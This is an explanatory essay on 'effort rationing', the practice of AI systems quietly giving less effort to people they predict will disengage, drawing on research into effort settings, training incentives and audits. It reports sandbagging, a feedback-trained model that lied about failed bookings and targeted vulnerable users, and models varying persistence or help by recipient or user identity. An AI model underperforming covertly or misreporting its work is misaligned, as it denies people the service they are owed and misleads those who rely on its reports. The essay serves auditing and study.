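# When AI systems give less effort to people they expect to disengage

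## What effort rationing is and what it is not

Effort rationing is the practice of giving a person less effort because they are predicted to disengage. It can arise in any AI system that serves many people, or the same people repeatedly, and can guess who will use its help. For example, a clinic might run an assistant that reminds patients to take their medicine. After some weeks, the assistant has a record of who opens its messages, who replies and who reports taking the pills. It may then treat two patients differently, without either knowing what the other receives. For the patient it predicts will respond, it looks through her earlier replies, works out which doses she tends to miss and writes about those. The patient it predicts will ignore it gets a stock message, less often, and no more messages once he goes silent.

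### The terms

A system's effort on a person's task consists of its reasoning, tool calls (such as running a search or a program), checking, retries, detail and later follow-up. Length is a poor measure of effort. An assistant that notices a patient forgets her evening dose at weekends and writes a one-line text in response has put in more effort than one that sends a three-paragraph template.

Disengagement means not following advice, dropping out, or not returning. A person can do one of these without the others. For example, a patient may read every message but take none of their pills, and another may stop coming back because they have recovered.

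A system rations effort if, on the same task, a higher estimated probability that the person will disengage causes it to give less effort. The estimate may be a score from a separate statistical model or something a language model picks up from the tone of a chat, and nobody needs to have written a rule that connects it to effort. This is still rationing when the estimate is accurate. The estimate predicts what the person will do, which is different from the benefit from effort, meaning how much better the person's outcome is with the effort than without it. The patient most likely to ignore a stock reminder may be the one whom a good reminder would help most.

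A principal is anyone on whose behalf the system acts. This usage follows Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave and lists three kinds of principal: the developer (Anthropic), the operators who build products on the model, and the users who talk to it. In the clinic's case, the patient is the user and the clinic is the operator, and they may want different things.

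Rationing is quiet when the person who gets less isn't told about it and can't detect it from the answer. If a clinic instructs its assistant to save effort for responsive patients, the rationing is still quiet for the patients, even though the clinic knows about it.

Less effort takes different forms depending on how long the system works with someone.

| Setting | What less effort looks like | What the person sees |
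|---|---|---|
| One chat | Less reasoning before the reply; a skipped search; a dose calculation the system does not recheck; general advice in answer to a particular question | A fluent answer, often of normal length |
| A long agent task | Reading fewer files; leaving tests unrun; giving up after the first failure; stopping early | A report that the work is done |
| Weeks of follow-up | Fewer reminders; stock wording; no question after a silence; no alert to a nurse | The messages that arrive, without any trace of those the system never sent |

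The person who gets less effort need not be a customer. Suppose a software team has an agent that reviews every proposed change to its code, and the team has been closing the agent's reports unread. The agent predicts that the team will ignore the next report too, so it reads only the changed lines, skips the tests and does not try to reproduce a bug it suspects. The team has disengaged by ignoring advice rather than by cancelling a subscription. But the team is the agent's principal and asked for a check, and it cannot tell from a report of "no problems found" whether the agent glanced at the code or tested it for an hour. It may rely on that report when the result matters.

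Both cases are illustrations, not incidents.

### Four behaviours that look similar

If a patient writes "just yes or no, please", the assistant can do all its checking and still give her the one-word answer she asked for. The case is harder to classify when she never asked for short messages and the assistant shortens them because she ignores long ones. Short messages may well serve her better, and shortening them is tailoring as long as the assistant does the same work behind them. If it also does less work because she seems unlikely to engage, it is rationing. It is often impossible to tell from the message alone which happened.

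When an assistant refuses openly, the person can look for help elsewhere. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, provided it makes clear that it is not helping. But an assistant can also ration effort openly. If it tells a patient who isn't replying, "I'll write once a week from now on, unless you want more," it is still giving him less because it expects him to disengage.

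Giving less effort to users on a cheaper plan is also different from effort rationing, because they agreed to pay less for a service that uses less computing. In real products, that agreement is a little less clear. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its coding tool, to medium. Claude Code users could change the setting by hand, but people on the Pro versions of Cowork, another Anthropic product, or of the Claude desktop app could not at the time. They had chosen a plan without choosing a level of effort. This was still not effort rationing, because the default did not depend on any prediction about the individual user.

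The last related concept is sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance for other motives. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a problem of safety testing, in which an AI agent that recognises a test may hide dangerous capabilities or do badly on purpose so that its developer releases it rather than deactivating or retraining it. The test triggers the poor work there, whereas effort rationing is triggered by a person who looks likely to disengage. A system that rations effort could therefore perform flawlessly in an evaluation that contains no such person. The constitution uses "deceptively sandbagging" more broadly, for any knowingly worse answer that the model passes off as its best, and quiet rationing could fall under that sense. The narrow sense is more useful to someone designing a test because it distinguishes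 the two triggers.

### Effort as a setting

In current language models, effort is partly a setting. Reasoning models produce intermediate text before and between their visible outputs, and developers can choose how much of this work to ask for. The text is measured in tokens, which are fragments of words that providers charge for. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of its developer documentation, lists five levels from low to max, with high as the default on most models and medium on two. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models has a similar scale, which starts at none for some models.

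*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that the software sends the chosen effort level to the model along with the request, and that training has taught the model how to behave at each level. She stresses that the level governs more than thinking time. At a higher level the model also opens more files, checks more of its work and does more of a task before it returns to the user. Her rule of thumb for diagnosing failures can also help identify rationing. She recommends a more capable model when the current one had the relevant context, clearly tried and still got it wrong, and more effort when it skipped a file or did not run the tests.

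Low effort settings produce much the same omissions as those in the table above. According to Anthropic's documentation, lower effort means fewer and terser tool calls, and the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, given long agent instructions at the low level, is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. The setting is a signal about behaviour, not a hard budget, so a Claude model at low effort still thinks about a sufficiently difficult problem, but less than it would at a higher level. Several recent models let the developer change the level from one message to the next. Anthropic recommends adjusting effort to the complexity of the task, but a developer could just as easily adjust it to a forecast about the person.

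Models also adjust effort by themselves. Fortune reported that Claude Opus 4.6 gained "adaptive thinking" in February 2026, which lets the model adjust how much reasoning it uses for each task. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. These adjustments are not rationing if they depend only on the task, but they would become rationing if they also depended on cues that the person was likely to disengage.

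How much a person loses at a low effort setting varies widely. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models at their various effort settings on four benchmarks, keeping tasks and prompts the same. On 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6-luna solved 49.4% at low effort and 70.8% at xhigh, the highest setting tested for that model. On 44 software-repair tasks with leaked answers removed, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 56.8% at low and 50.0% at xhigh, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a sample. The effect on checking was more consistent. On the repair tasks, all eight models verified their work more at the highest setting than at the lowest, in both successful and failed attempts. This matters most for a code-reviewing agent, whose whole job is checking, and OpenAI lists code review among the common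 uses of xhigh, the second-highest level on its scale.

Starting with little effort doesn't have to leave anyone with worse work. Sun and colleagues also tried starting at the lowest effort setting and retrying at the highest only when an outside check showed that the first attempt had failed. This matched or beat the success rate of always using the highest setting, for every model and benchmark they tested. Their method adds effort when the work fails, whereas a system that rations effort withholds it because of a guess about the person and may never find out that the work was poor.

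### Why the person cannot tell

Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, a service whose adequacy the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. The idea comes from economics, where Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, apply the term to goods and services where an expert knows more than the consumer about the quality the consumer needs. For example, a mechanic both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair, and the customer cannot tell from the working car whether a smaller repair would have been enough.

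A seller in that position can provide too much, provide too little, or charge for work never done. Research on language models has concentrated on buyers who pay too much. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) examines providers' incentives to exploit what customers cannot verify about the service they are billed for. Sun and colleagues measure needless effort and find that, on tasks a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Effort rationing means providing too little. Neither paper tests for that, let alone for effort that varies with a prediction about the person. The same reasoning still applies, because it depends on what the buyer can observe, which is the same whether the seller provides too much or too little.

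If anything the person is worse placed. A motorist whose mechanic did too little will often find out when the car breaks down again. When a patient who got thin reminders misses his pills, the failure is the very thing the assistant predicted, and everyone, the patient included, has an explanation to hand that leaves the assistant out of it. (Whether the thin reminders helped to cause the failure is a separate question, and a hard one.)

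The answer itself also reveals little about how much effort went into it. OpenAI hides the reasoning text even from developers, though it gives them a count of the reasoning tokens. A patient using the clinic's app would see that count only if the clinic chose to display it. Anthropic notes that effort barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies, so length is no guide either. A single result is also weak evidence of effort. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol from high to xhigh on the terminal tasks, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. They ran each task once per setting, so some of those reversals are due to chance. A user also sees only one run and has nothing to compare it to. Detecting rationing would require giving the system the same task twice and changing only what it predicts about the person.

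Even a crude, general reduction in effort can be hard to identify, as a case from spring 2026 suggests. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium for everyone, and explained the change in a dialog inside the product. In its internal tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and on April 7 the company reversed the change. Two other faults made the tool worse that spring, one beginning while the lower default was still in force and the other after its reversal. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that neither staff use nor internal evaluations initially reproduced the problems.

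One of those other faults resembles effort rationing. To make old sessions resume faster, engineers had the software clear earlier reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn, so people who had stepped away came back to a forgetful, repetitive assistant. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. The harm was accidental and did not involve a prediction about any user.

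A cut in effort tied to predicted disengagement would be harder to detect than either of these. It would affect only some users, so averages across all users might barely change, and if the predictions were reasonably accurate, those affected would be the least likely to complain.

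## Finding where the behaviour could come from

An auditor who suspects that a system rations effort should examine how it works before reading its answers, because answers reveal little about the effort behind them. A system can come to give less effort to people it expects to disengage because somebody wrote a rule, because training rewarded it, or because the model absorbed the habit from human text. A written rule leaves traces in code and settings, while the other two causes are harder to detect. The evidence on training concerns related behaviours, not effort rationing itself, and the idea that models pick up the habit from text is a hypothesis based on how they learn.

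### A written allocation rule

A developer can arrive at rationing by ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, with no ill will towards anyone. Suppose the clinic's assistant can spend e minutes of computing on a patient. Let p be the chance that the patient follows through, b the worth of the work to a patient who does, and c the cost of a minute. Assume also that each further minute adds less than the one before, so that value grows with the square root of e. The expected value minus the cost is then

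p·b·√e − c·e

Effort is at its best level when one more minute brings in exactly what it costs. The first term rises at a rate of p·b/(2√e). Setting that equal to c gives √e = p·b/2c, and therefore

e = (p·b/2c)²

Effort is proportional to p², so halving p cuts effort to a quarter. With b = 10 and c = 1, a patient with an 80% chance of following through gets 16 minutes and a patient with a 40% chance gets 4.

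The exact fraction depends on the assumption that value grows with the square root of effort. If value grew with the fourth root instead, halving p would leave about 40% of the effort. With a logarithmic curve, p·b·ln(1 + e), the best effort is p·b/c − 1, so anyone for whom p·b is at or below c gets no effort. All of these curves give less effort at a lower p, but how much less depends on the choice of curve, which the developer may never have examined.

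In the formula, effort depends on the product p·b, not on engagement alone. If the 40% patient stood to gain twice as much from good reminders, he would get the same 16 minutes. But p is easy to estimate from message logs, while estimating b requires knowing what would have happened without the help. A developer who cannot measure b will be tempted to give everyone the same value, and differences in effort would then depend only on p.

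The derivation also treats p as fixed, which assumes that the reminder doesn't make the patient more likely to follow through, even though that is its purpose. Suppose instead that the second patient's chance is 40% with no effort and rises by five percentage points for each unit of √e. The net value becomes 10·(0.4 + 0.05√e)·√e − e, or 4√e − 0.5e, which peaks at 16 minutes rather than 4, when his chance of following through is 60%. A clinic that used the fixed 40% in the rule would give him a quarter of the effort that maximises its net value.

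In a real product, the rule may be a churn score (an estimate of how likely a customer is to leave) used to choose whether a large or a small model answers, or a line in the assistant's instructions to concentrate on responsive patients. It rarely looks like a formula. An auditor can list every field that records or predicts engagement, such as "days since last reply", and check whether any of them affects the effort level, the choice of model, the limits on tool calls and retries, or the follow-up schedule. If one does, it also helps to know whether anyone estimated b separately and whether the data behind p came from people who had received full effort.

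### Rewards that stop when the user leaves

Training can produce the same dependence without anyone specifying it. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to get more reward over an episode, and for an assistant, an episode naturally ends when the user leaves. The assistant then gets reward from later turns only if the user stays. If it receives a reward of 1 per turn and the user stays after each turn with probability s, the expected total is 1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s). That is 10 for a user who stays with probability 0.9 and 2 for a user who stays with probability 0.5.

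Now suppose that reading carefully through the user's history lowers today's reward by 1 and adds 0.3 to the reward on every later turn. The later gains total 2.7 on average with the first user and 0.3 with the second, so training would favour the careful read for the first user but not for the second.

Effort can also persuade people to stay, which complicates the incentive. If good work on one turn raises the chance of staying by five points, that increase is worth 0.5 in future reward with the loyal user and 0.1 with the wavering one, because a loyal user who stays brings five times as much future reward. But the loyal user already stays 90% of the time, so their chance can rise by at most ten points, while the wavering user's can rise by up to fifty. If careful work raises the wavering user's chance by more than five times as much as the loyal user's, the incentive reverses and training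 favours extra effort for the people most likely to leave. We cannot tell from theory alone which of these happens.

The most developed mathematical treatment comes from recommender systems. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the payoff of the one it chose. In *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022) added users who can leave. Each user has a hidden type. The recommender shows an item from some category, and the user clicks with a probability that depends on her type and the category. If she clicks, the recommender earns 1 and she stays for another round. If she does not click, she may leave for good, and she always leaves in the case they solve in full, which has two types and two categories.

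The recommender cannot see the type, so it keeps a belief β that the user is of type x rather than y. Write P(a,x) for the chance that type x clicks on category a. After a click, Bayes' rule updates the belief to

β′ = β·P(a,x) / [β·P(a,x) + (1 − β)·P(a,y)]

and the expected number of clicks still to come satisfies

V(β) = [β·P(a,x) + (1 − β)·P(a,y)]·(1 + V(β′))

The term in square brackets in the second equation is the chance of a click. It multiplies all later reward because it is also the chance that the user stays.

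In a worked example by Ben-Porat and colleagues, type x users click on category 1 50% of the time and on category 2 40% of the time. Type y users, who make up 60% of all users, click 28% and 39% of the time. The best policy shows category 2 until the seventh round and then category 1 until the user leaves. They prove that when the two types prefer different categories and type x is more likely than type y to click on either one, the best policy either shows one category throughout or switches once, when the recommender's belief about the user's type crosses a threshold.

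Under the update rule, with the paper's numbers, the belief that the user is type x has risen from 40% to only about 44% when the policy switches. The user is still more likely to be type y, and the switch cuts a type-y user's chance of clicking from 39% to 28%. The policy switches anyway because a well-served type-x user brings in more clicks later. The advantage in this example is tiny (the paper's lower bound, against always showing category 2, is about 0.00001 clicks per user), but the example shows that an optimal policy can serve the more likely type worse for the sake of the type that will stay longer.

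This model concerns which item to show, not how hard to work, and showing any category takes the recommender the same effort. If category 1 stood for careful work and category 2 for quick work, and both types of user preferred careful work, the best policy would be careful work for everyone, because Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that a category preferred by both types is always the right one to show. For the best policy to ration effort, training must also penalise effort. An auditor should therefore look for training that combines a reward that ends when the user leaves with a penalty on tokens, tool calls or waiting time.

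### Training on feedback and retention

The clearest demonstration that feedback training can make a model treat people differently comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even then, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In therapy-style chats, some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

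Another setting that Williams and colleagues tested is more closely related to effort. The assistant's booking tool always failed, and users could not see the failure but gave poor feedback when they heard about it. The assistant learned either to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, it stopped lying about the booking and talked users out of trips more often.

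Neither experiment involved disengagement, but both show that a model can learn to treat a small group of people differently without anyone intending it. A model could plausibly learn to vary its effort in the same way. A person who will leave whatever happens gives the same feedback to a careful answer and a careless one, usually none at all. If training also penalises the extra effort of a careful answer, the model gains no reward by being careful with that person. It would be straightforward to test this hypothesis by repeating the set-up with simulated users who leave regardless of the answer, and penalising the model for each token it uses.

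A user leaving without comment is not a reliable sign that the answer failed. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trains language models to imitate users, notes that people typically leave without giving explicit feedback, and that they often end a conversation because they got what they came for. Training that counts every departure as a failure will therefore penalise some answers that gave users what they needed.

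Later work on real users found a general reduction in follow-up questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Meta's assistant to earn "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can leave on a message. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. In a live test, the more heavily trained version earned 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness, as scored by a separate model, fell by 16%. Users tend to leave hearts on goodbyes, and the model learned to say goodbye. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, though the length of their answers barely changed.

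The repeated goodbyes happened across all users, so they are not effort rationing. They resemble it in one respect, because Han and colleagues saw them most often when a message was unclear or contained no definite request. A person who is losing interest might also write short, vague messages, and will probably leave if the assistant responds by closing the conversation.

Retention has proved hard to train on directly. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) worked on Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. They built a model that uses a conversation to make 39 predictions about the user, including whether they will abandon the session within a few messages and whether they will return within one, three or seven days. They then trained the chatbot to favour replies with better predicted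 consequences. In simulated conversations, choosing replies by the return predictions alone raised predicted retention by 0.78 percentage points. Choosing them by a combination of 26 predictions, including some about insight, appreciation and complaints, raised it by 1.54 points. A single reply has so little effect on whether someone comes back next week that the return predictions barely differed between candidate replies.

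In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, the trained version raised seven-day retention by 2.60 points. It also shortened sessions by 19%, with no clear change in the total time users spent. Sessions may have been shorter because the system put in less effort or because people got what they needed sooner. The test compared whole groups, so it cannot show whether the users most likely to leave received less effort than the others.

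Ash's training uses a forecast of disengagement at every turn, which is one thing rationing effort would require, but how it uses the forecast matters more. Zhu and colleagues take the chatbot's lowest-scoring turns, generate alternative replies and train the chatbot to prefer the best over the worst. Both replies belong to the same conversation, so a user's general tendency to leave lowers both scores and largely cancels out. Starting from low-scoring turns may even focus extra training on users the system expects to leave.

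*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each prompt, the system generates several replies and keeps the best one as a training example only if its score reaches a fixed threshold. One signal Meta uses to choose these examples is p(continue), the predicted chance that the user will write again within ten minutes. If p(continue) counts towards the threshold, conversations with people who are about to leave will miss it more often, however good the reply, and the model will see fewer examples of good work for such people. This effect is inferred from the design and was not measured. A later training stage has the opposite tendency, because it deliberately picks prompts on which the replies score badly or unevenly.

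Success metrics are also worth checking. Nie and colleagues report gains of up to 19.4% in engagement depth, which they average only over people who used the product at least once during the test week, so anyone who stopped using it before then is left out. Their other main metric, engagement breadth, does count those people, but a team that tracked only depth could lose its least engaged users and see the average rise.

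Recommender systems explicitly include user retention in their objective. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), on ranking related Pins, defines an ideal objective that rewards the system when a user returns or stays active within a set window, with later rewards discounted. An assistant trained on a similar objective could give less effort to people it expects to leave, but it could just as easily try to keep people talking. In the chat logs analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), messages expressing romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. This is only a correlation, but rewarding an assistant when users stay would favour any behaviour that goes with long conversations, and careful work is only one possibility.

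### Reward models that react to the person

Much of this training relies on a reward model, which scores answers to provide a training signal for the assistant. If the scores depend on who is asking, the assistant could learn to treat people differently even if its training includes no retention data. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) tested three reward models for this. GPT-4o first answered 127 questions without any information about the user. Each reward model then scored the same answers seven times, once with no description of the user and once with each of six psychological profiles. One profile, called Distressed-Vulnerable, describes a user who is anxious, unsure of themselves and in need of reassurance.

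Two of the reward models shifted their scores in opposite directions when the prompt described a distressed user instead of nobody. For identical answers, ArmoRM's average score rose by 0.76 standard deviations (Cohen's d), while Skywork's fell by 1.12.

| Reward model | Distressed user | Range over all six profiles |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 to +0.77 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −0.89 to −1.16 |
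| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.02 to −1.12 |

The last column substantially changes how these results should be read. Skywork marked answers down by almost the same amount for every profile, including the confident and ambitious one, so its penalty is tied to the presence of a profile rather than the user's distress. ArmoRM's scores do vary with the user, but it scored answers as generously for a secure, self-directed user as for a distressed one.

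Harry and colleagues conclude that an assistant trained with Skywork would learn to give vulnerable users lower priority, but this does not follow from their numbers. Many training methods compare several answers to the same prompt, so a penalty that applies equally to all of them has no effect. To teach carelessness, a reward model would have to narrow or reverse the gap in score between careful and careless answers when the user seems distressed. The experiment could not show this because it scored only one answer per question. The questions were also matters of opinion and everyday dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend that a haircut looks bad, where extra checking would achieve little. Distress is also different from disengagement, since an anxious person may follow advice exactly.

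A uniform penalty can still cause problems when training uses a fixed cut-off. A drop of one standard deviation could push a large share of good answers below the cut-off, removing them from the training data for anyone with a profile. An auditor with access to the reward model can check for both problems by scoring a careful and a careless answer to the same task, with and without signs that the user is about to leave. Training methods that compare answers depend on the gap between the two scores, while fixed cut-offs depend on the scores' absolute level. Harry and colleagues argue that neither should change with the user's psychology.

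### Habits inherited from human text

Before any of this training, a language model learns to predict text that people wrote, including text about people they had given up on. Sales manuals include advice to find out whether a customer is serious before spending time on him. Clinicians describe some patients as "non-compliant" or "difficult", and may then write them shorter plans than they otherwise would have. A model that learns to continue these documents could also learn the connection between how a person is described and how much effort they receive.

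A word like "non-compliant" may record a guess rather than an observation. A clinician might expect a patient not to follow medical advice because of the patient's manner or circumstances, or because of something the patient has done, and the word does not show which.

Readers could then pick up the guess from written descriptions. For example, two chart notes could describe the same man in pain, one neutrally and the other with a hint that he ignores advice. A doctor who reads the second note might propose less treatment before meeting him. An assistant that reads the clinic's records before writing to a patient is in the same position.

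Experiments on language models are needed to find out whether they respond in this way. Evidence about how doctors behave cannot settle this, partly because later training may weaken or remove what a model learned from its initial training text. A developer can narrow down the source of the behaviour by comparing versions of the same model. If the version from before feedback training already does less for a patient described as non-compliant in the record, feedback training did not create the behaviour, though it may have strengthened it.

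A clinic that buys a ready-made model has no access to earlier versions, but it controls what the model reads. It can check that material for fields and phrases that judge the person, such as "poor historian", "frequent no-show" or "unmotivated". "Missed three of the last five appointments" gives the assistant the same information as "unreliable" without judging the patient, and it allows for other explanations, such as a bus route that stopped running.

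AI systems will write some of these verdicts themselves. An assistant that works with a patient for months usually keeps notes, because the full history is too long to reread each time. After ten unanswered messages, it may write "patient disengaged" and discard the messages. Every later session then starts from that label, even if the patient had only changed his phone number.

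## What experiments on language models show

None of the studies discussed here varies only how likely a person seems to disengage and measures how much work the model does. The closest one varies how a medical record describes a patient, including how well he follows advice, but it measures which treatment a model recommends, not how much work it does. Another measures effort by counting how often a model retries a failed step, but it varies who receives a payment. The others vary the user's identity or the organisation a program is for. These studies can make effort rationing more or less plausible, but they don't show whether it happens.

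### Medical notes that blame the patient

In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested whether models recommend less care when a medical note uses stigmatising language. They wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis, and fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain but does not show up in laboratory tests. They then swapped in up to 21 stigmatising phrases, seven of each of three types. "Doubt" phrases present the patient's account as unreliable ("claims", "insists"). "Blame" phrases treat missed care as a personal failing ("noncompliant", "refused", "no-showed"). "Maligning" phrases insult or stereotype the patient ("narcotic dependent"). They left vital signs and laboratory results unchanged.

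The researchers gave the notes to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each note had 15 versions, one neutral and 14 with different types and amounts of stigmatising language. Each version had 128 variants that differed in details such as the patient's name, age, gender and race, for a total of 1,920 queries per model for each condition. For each query, the model had to choose one of four actions, which the researchers had scored in advance.

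| Condition | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | Morphine, or a low dose of the stronger opioid hydromorphone | A higher dose of hydromorphone |
| Obesity with knee pain | Continue the current plan | Order an MRI scan, or refer to a surgeon | Both |
| Cirrhosis | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also admit to hospital to drain fluid, or also refer for a transplant evaluation | All of these |
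| Fibromyalgia | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also offer the drug pregabalin, or also complete forms for changes at work | All of these |

A model that chose the 100-point action for half the variants of a note and a 50-point action for the other half would average 75. The researchers then subtracted the same model's average on the neutral note, so a model that recommends little care for everyone does not count as biased.

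All nine models recommended less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single such sentence shifted the recommendations significantly, and more sentences shifted them further. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted most and GLM-5.0 least. Recommendations for fibromyalgia changed more than those for other conditions, perhaps because the note contains little objective evidence to set against the writer's tone. Letting the models reason for longer reduced the effect but did not remove it.

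The one-sentence result matters for assistants that keep notes about the people they help, because a memory entry such as "patient disengaged" is as short as the phrases in this experiment. However, Huang and colleagues tested notes written in a clinician's voice, not a model's.

The researchers also had each model fill in a questionnaire that measures clinicians' attitudes to a patient. Its ten items are answered on a five-point scale, and a higher total means a more positive attitude. Some items cover how much the clinician likes or respects the patient, and others cover how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort, abuse drugs, manipulate staff or fail to comply with medical advice. The totals fell sharply for every model and every condition, even where treatment scores barely changed.

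The item on compliance nearly asks the model to predict disengagement. But Huang and colleagues report the total attitude score, which could fall because the model expects less compliance or because it reports less liking or respect. The results for the three types of language also count against predicted non-compliance as the main cause of the lower treatment scores. Doubt lowered those scores the most, and blame and maligning lowered them somewhat less. If predicted non-compliance were the main cause, blame should have had the largest effect, because it is the type most directly about following advice. Doubt could lower the scores in another way. A model that reads that a patient "claims" to be no better may conclude that his symptoms are milder than he says, and would then recommend less treatment even if it expected him to take his pills. Blame did have the largest effect on the attitude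 scores, so the models may well have expected less compliance from these patients, but the study does not show that this expectation changed the treatment they recommended.

The neutral notes also mention missed appointments and untaken medicine. In both versions, the cirrhosis patient has trouble getting to the pharmacy and does not take his diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) consistently. The neutral note says he "has not been able to", while the other calls him "intermittently noncompliant" and puts the word "trouble" in quotation marks. Both notes give almost the same evidence about his future behaviour. The model might treat the wording as a sign that he is unreliable. It might also be repeating a habit from human medical writing, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

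The stigmatised notes differ from the neutral ones in some facts as well as in framing, although Huang and colleagues describe the changes as purely a matter of framing. In the neutral fibromyalgia note, the patient is eager to try a drug so that he can exercise. In the fully stigmatised one, he refuses to exercise unless he gets a drug. The sickle cell patient swears at a nurse only in the stigmatised note. A careful doctor might reasonably take these new facts into account, so some of the effect of the fully stigmatised notes may come from them. This is less of a concern for the one-sentence versions, most of which would not have included these facts.

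The scoring also has limits. For cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, the zero-point action is only to stress the importance of following treatment. That looks like the natural response to a note full of words like "noncompliant", so the list of options may have enlarged the effect. The scale also assumes that more care is better, which is debatable for an MRI scan of a sore knee. Choosing a transplant referral takes a model no more work than choosing a lecture, so the experiment measures how much care the model recommends for the patient but doesn't measure how carefully it read his note. Either way, the patient loses out if a clinic acts on a recommendation for less care.

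Changing the patient's name, age, gender or race had far less effect than changing the language of the note. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026), an audit of four open-weight models (models that anyone can download), also found no racial or sex difference that survived statistical correction across six written cases. The audit used short, single-turn questions and lists stigmatising language as a subject for future testing. Turning reasoning on or off, or running a different copy of the same model, changed the answers more than any change to the patient's identity did. A clinic could therefore run a thorough demographic audit, find nothing, and still have an assistant that recommends less for a patient whose record says "no-showed".

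### Retries on a failing payment

The clearest evidence that a model's effort can depend on something other than its instructions comes from an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a paper about models whose own values influence their work without the user's knowledge. The researchers gave three models access to a Bitcoin wallet and told them to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient, such as a charity or a political party. The payment tool always returned an error. The researchers counted how many times a model tried to send the money before it gave up, in 50 runs for each recipient.

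They also asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how much it would like a ten-dollar donation to go to that recipient. The models tended to try more often for recipients they rated higher. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation between recipients that is associated with the ratings, about 38%, 25% and 18%.

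These correlations are uncertain. Each is based on only about fifteen recipients, and with so few, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.5. Only Claude's is clearly above that. Betley and colleagues also left out runs in which the model refused to pay, to separate persistence from willingness. GPT-5.5 refused to pay the Trump campaign in 47 of 50 runs, so its average for that recipient comes from only three runs. Gemini was so persistent that 106 of its 850 runs hit the 300-turn limit, so its true averages for some recipients are higher than the recorded ones.

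Liking also explained only part of the difference in effort. Claude and Gemini tried hardest when they could choose the recipient themselves, harder than when the researchers assigned them the same recipients, but GPT-5.5 did not.

The experiment varies the recipient of a payment and keeps the user the same. The user still gets less, because the model made fewer attempts at the payment she requested based on who would receive the money. In a sample run, Claude tried to pay an animal charity three times, waiting longer after each failure. It then reported the three failures accurately and offered to keep trying. A user who read that report would know what the model had done, but not that it might have tried more often for another charity.

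The experiment shows that an agent's persistence depends on more than the task and the error messages. But it gives no evidence that a model would also give up sooner on a person who seems likely to leave, since a model could be sensitive to a disliked recipient and not to an unresponsive user. Researchers could easily adapt the set-up to test this by keeping the recipient fixed and changing whether the user has acted on the agent's previous reports.

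### Who the user is

One study, *user awareness in frontier models* by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, varies the user and records how often the model reasons. It builds on the fact that Claude Code puts the email address of the user's account into the text the model reads. The researchers created 280 user identities, each with an email address and a short memory file, in four groups of 70: well-known AI people, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields and ordinary members of the US public. The model worked through the same four kinds of task for every identity, and none of the tasks related to who was asking.

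The Claude models in this study choose when to reason before answering, and they did so more often for famous people in AI. On borderline harmful requests, such as how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes, Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned first in 19% of trials with ordinary users. The rate was ten percentage points higher for the famous group and reached 51% for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

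Help also varied by person. On the same borderline requests, Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, received substantive help 8.1 percentage points more often than the average member of the public. Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of language models, received it 13 points less often. Both were among the more extreme cases in a large set of people, and differences between group averages on other measures were much smaller.

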